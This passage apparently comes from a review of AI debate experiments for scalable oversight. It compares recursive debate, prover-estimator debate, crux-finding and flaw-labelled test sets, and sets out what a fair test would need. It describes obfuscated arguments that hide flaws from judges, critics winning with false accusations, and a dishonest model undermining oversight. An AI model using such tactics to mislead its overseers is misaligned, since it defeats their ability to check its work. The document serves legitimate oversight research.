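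A commenter objected that macro-F1 favours a judge who accepts and rejects answers about equally often, as judges in debates tend to do. Elasky and colleagues then published plain accuracy figures, which were also higher for debate than for consultancy. The gains were about 11 percentage points on each logic pairing and 8 on code for the larger Qwen pair, but only 2.5 and 5 on the two maths pairings that had improved. The commenter also said, fairly, that a critic who is free to agree is more like the judge's assistant than an opponent, which limits what the experiment can show about debaters who are trying to win.

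Elasky and colleagues say that concerns about obfuscated arguments don't directly apply to their protocol because the theory assumes one argument and one rebuttal, but the theory actually follows a tree of claims through many rounds. A better reason is that their debaters don't split claims and their judge sees the complete solution. This leaves less room to hide a flaw, but only because the solutions are short enough to read.

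### Has anyone compared debate with and without decomposition?

No experiment with language models published by early December 2026 appears to compare the same debaters with and without a claim tree. The nearest comparison is in *Debate as Reward* (2026), which trains a model to propose research ideas. A panel of four roles, all played by the same model, judges whether a proposed idea matches the method in a real paper's abstract. An analyst breaks both texts into components, and a critic challenges the analyst's reasoning. When the analyst was removed, 78% of the matches the panel accepted were correct, compared with about 90% when the critic was removed instead.

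On this task, splitting the material mattered more than criticising it. However, the analyst had no claim to defend. In recursive debate, the side that splits the claim may benefit from a confusing split, and removing a neutral analyst from a panel does not test whether this happens.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, also have models narrow a dispute. Two models with different answers look for the crux, a single premise or step that their disagreement depends on, and either may adopt the other's answer. On three sets of expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% after an ordinary debate. One of the two answers is right in this set-up, so picking at random would score 50%.

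Finding a crux resembles choosing a branch, but the method goes down only one level at a time and has no recursive tree. It also lets the models change their positions, so some of the improvement may come from the models agreeing rather than from the judge having a smaller question to decide. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are generally trying to find the truth, and state that a dishonest model would make their method as vulnerable as debate.

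Some large-scale training already has a recursive element. Li and colleagues mention a system for mathematical reasoning in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism, but each critic still has to find the mistake without the help of a tree of subclaims.

Test sets with known flaws exist too, though not for claim trees. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains long solutions in medicine, maths, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. Experts confirmed that each solution was correct or marked its errors. For some of the sets, models wrote the flawed solutions on request and people reviewed them. Researchers can use these labels to check whether a debater exposed the real error or won with a false accusation. Such labels would have been useful for assessing the critics described above, who often won without exposing the real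 error.

But an expert can find the flaws in such a set. A test for obfuscation needs a flaw that the test's builder can locate but neither debater can. One way to create such a flaw is to multiply two secret primes. The builder then knows, at every level of the debate, which claim about whether an interval contains a factor is false. This would test the protocols on the clearest known case of obfuscation, but it would reveal little about how often the problem arises in medicine or software.

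### What a good test would need

A fair comparison would change only the protocol and keep the questions, debaters and judge the same. It would include a judge who reads only the solution, a debate with one critique, recursive debate and prover-estimator debate. Adding random checks of subclaims from the same tree would show whether having an opponent improves the results. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) provides a common score for such comparisons, but its demonstration used only 100 questions and one judge model.

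The protocols would also need equal budgets, because in Arcadia Alignment's Lean results an apparent benefit of debate disappeared once the solver could think for longer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* recommends recording what judges believe before a debate, because otherwise a judge who already knew the answer looks like one who learned it from the debate. Its finding about weaker models is also a reason to include human judges.

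Brown-Cohen and Irving think the prover-estimator debate protocol may be too restrictive to train on as written. They think a practical version should keep the division of roles, the prover's bets on the estimator's inconsistencies, and the final human ruling. Guan and Hou kept the division of roles but describe no such bets. They recommend that the next attempt first check that the judge model gives stable verdicts and that the prover breaks claims into sensible subclaims, then train the estimator alone, and test obfuscation only once joint training works.

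In her 2025 comments on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes also asked for informed, well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each debate. This is easier when the standard is very high reliability, as she wanted, than when it is a small margin over a baseline, because detecting a small margin takes so many debates that each one has to be cheap and shallow. For example, distinguishing 95% accuracy from 90% typically takes more than 400 questions for each method.

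A high standard makes it possible to rule methods out with smaller experiments. A method that is right 80% of the time has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 14 debates. Showing that a method works is harder. It takes about 300 debates without a failure to be 95% confident that a method is right more than 99% of the time. Irving agreed with Barnes about the standard and said it had set her physics experiments apart from some of the later work.

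The questions should also provoke obfuscated arguments, as the datasets Irving hoped to build would. Otherwise, accuracy can be high just because nobody attempted such an argument. Pfau's questions about textbook proofs would also test whether honest debaters can find sturdy arguments about matters of taste. Irving encouraged Barnes and Pfau to design the experiment together, and Barnes agreed to talk.
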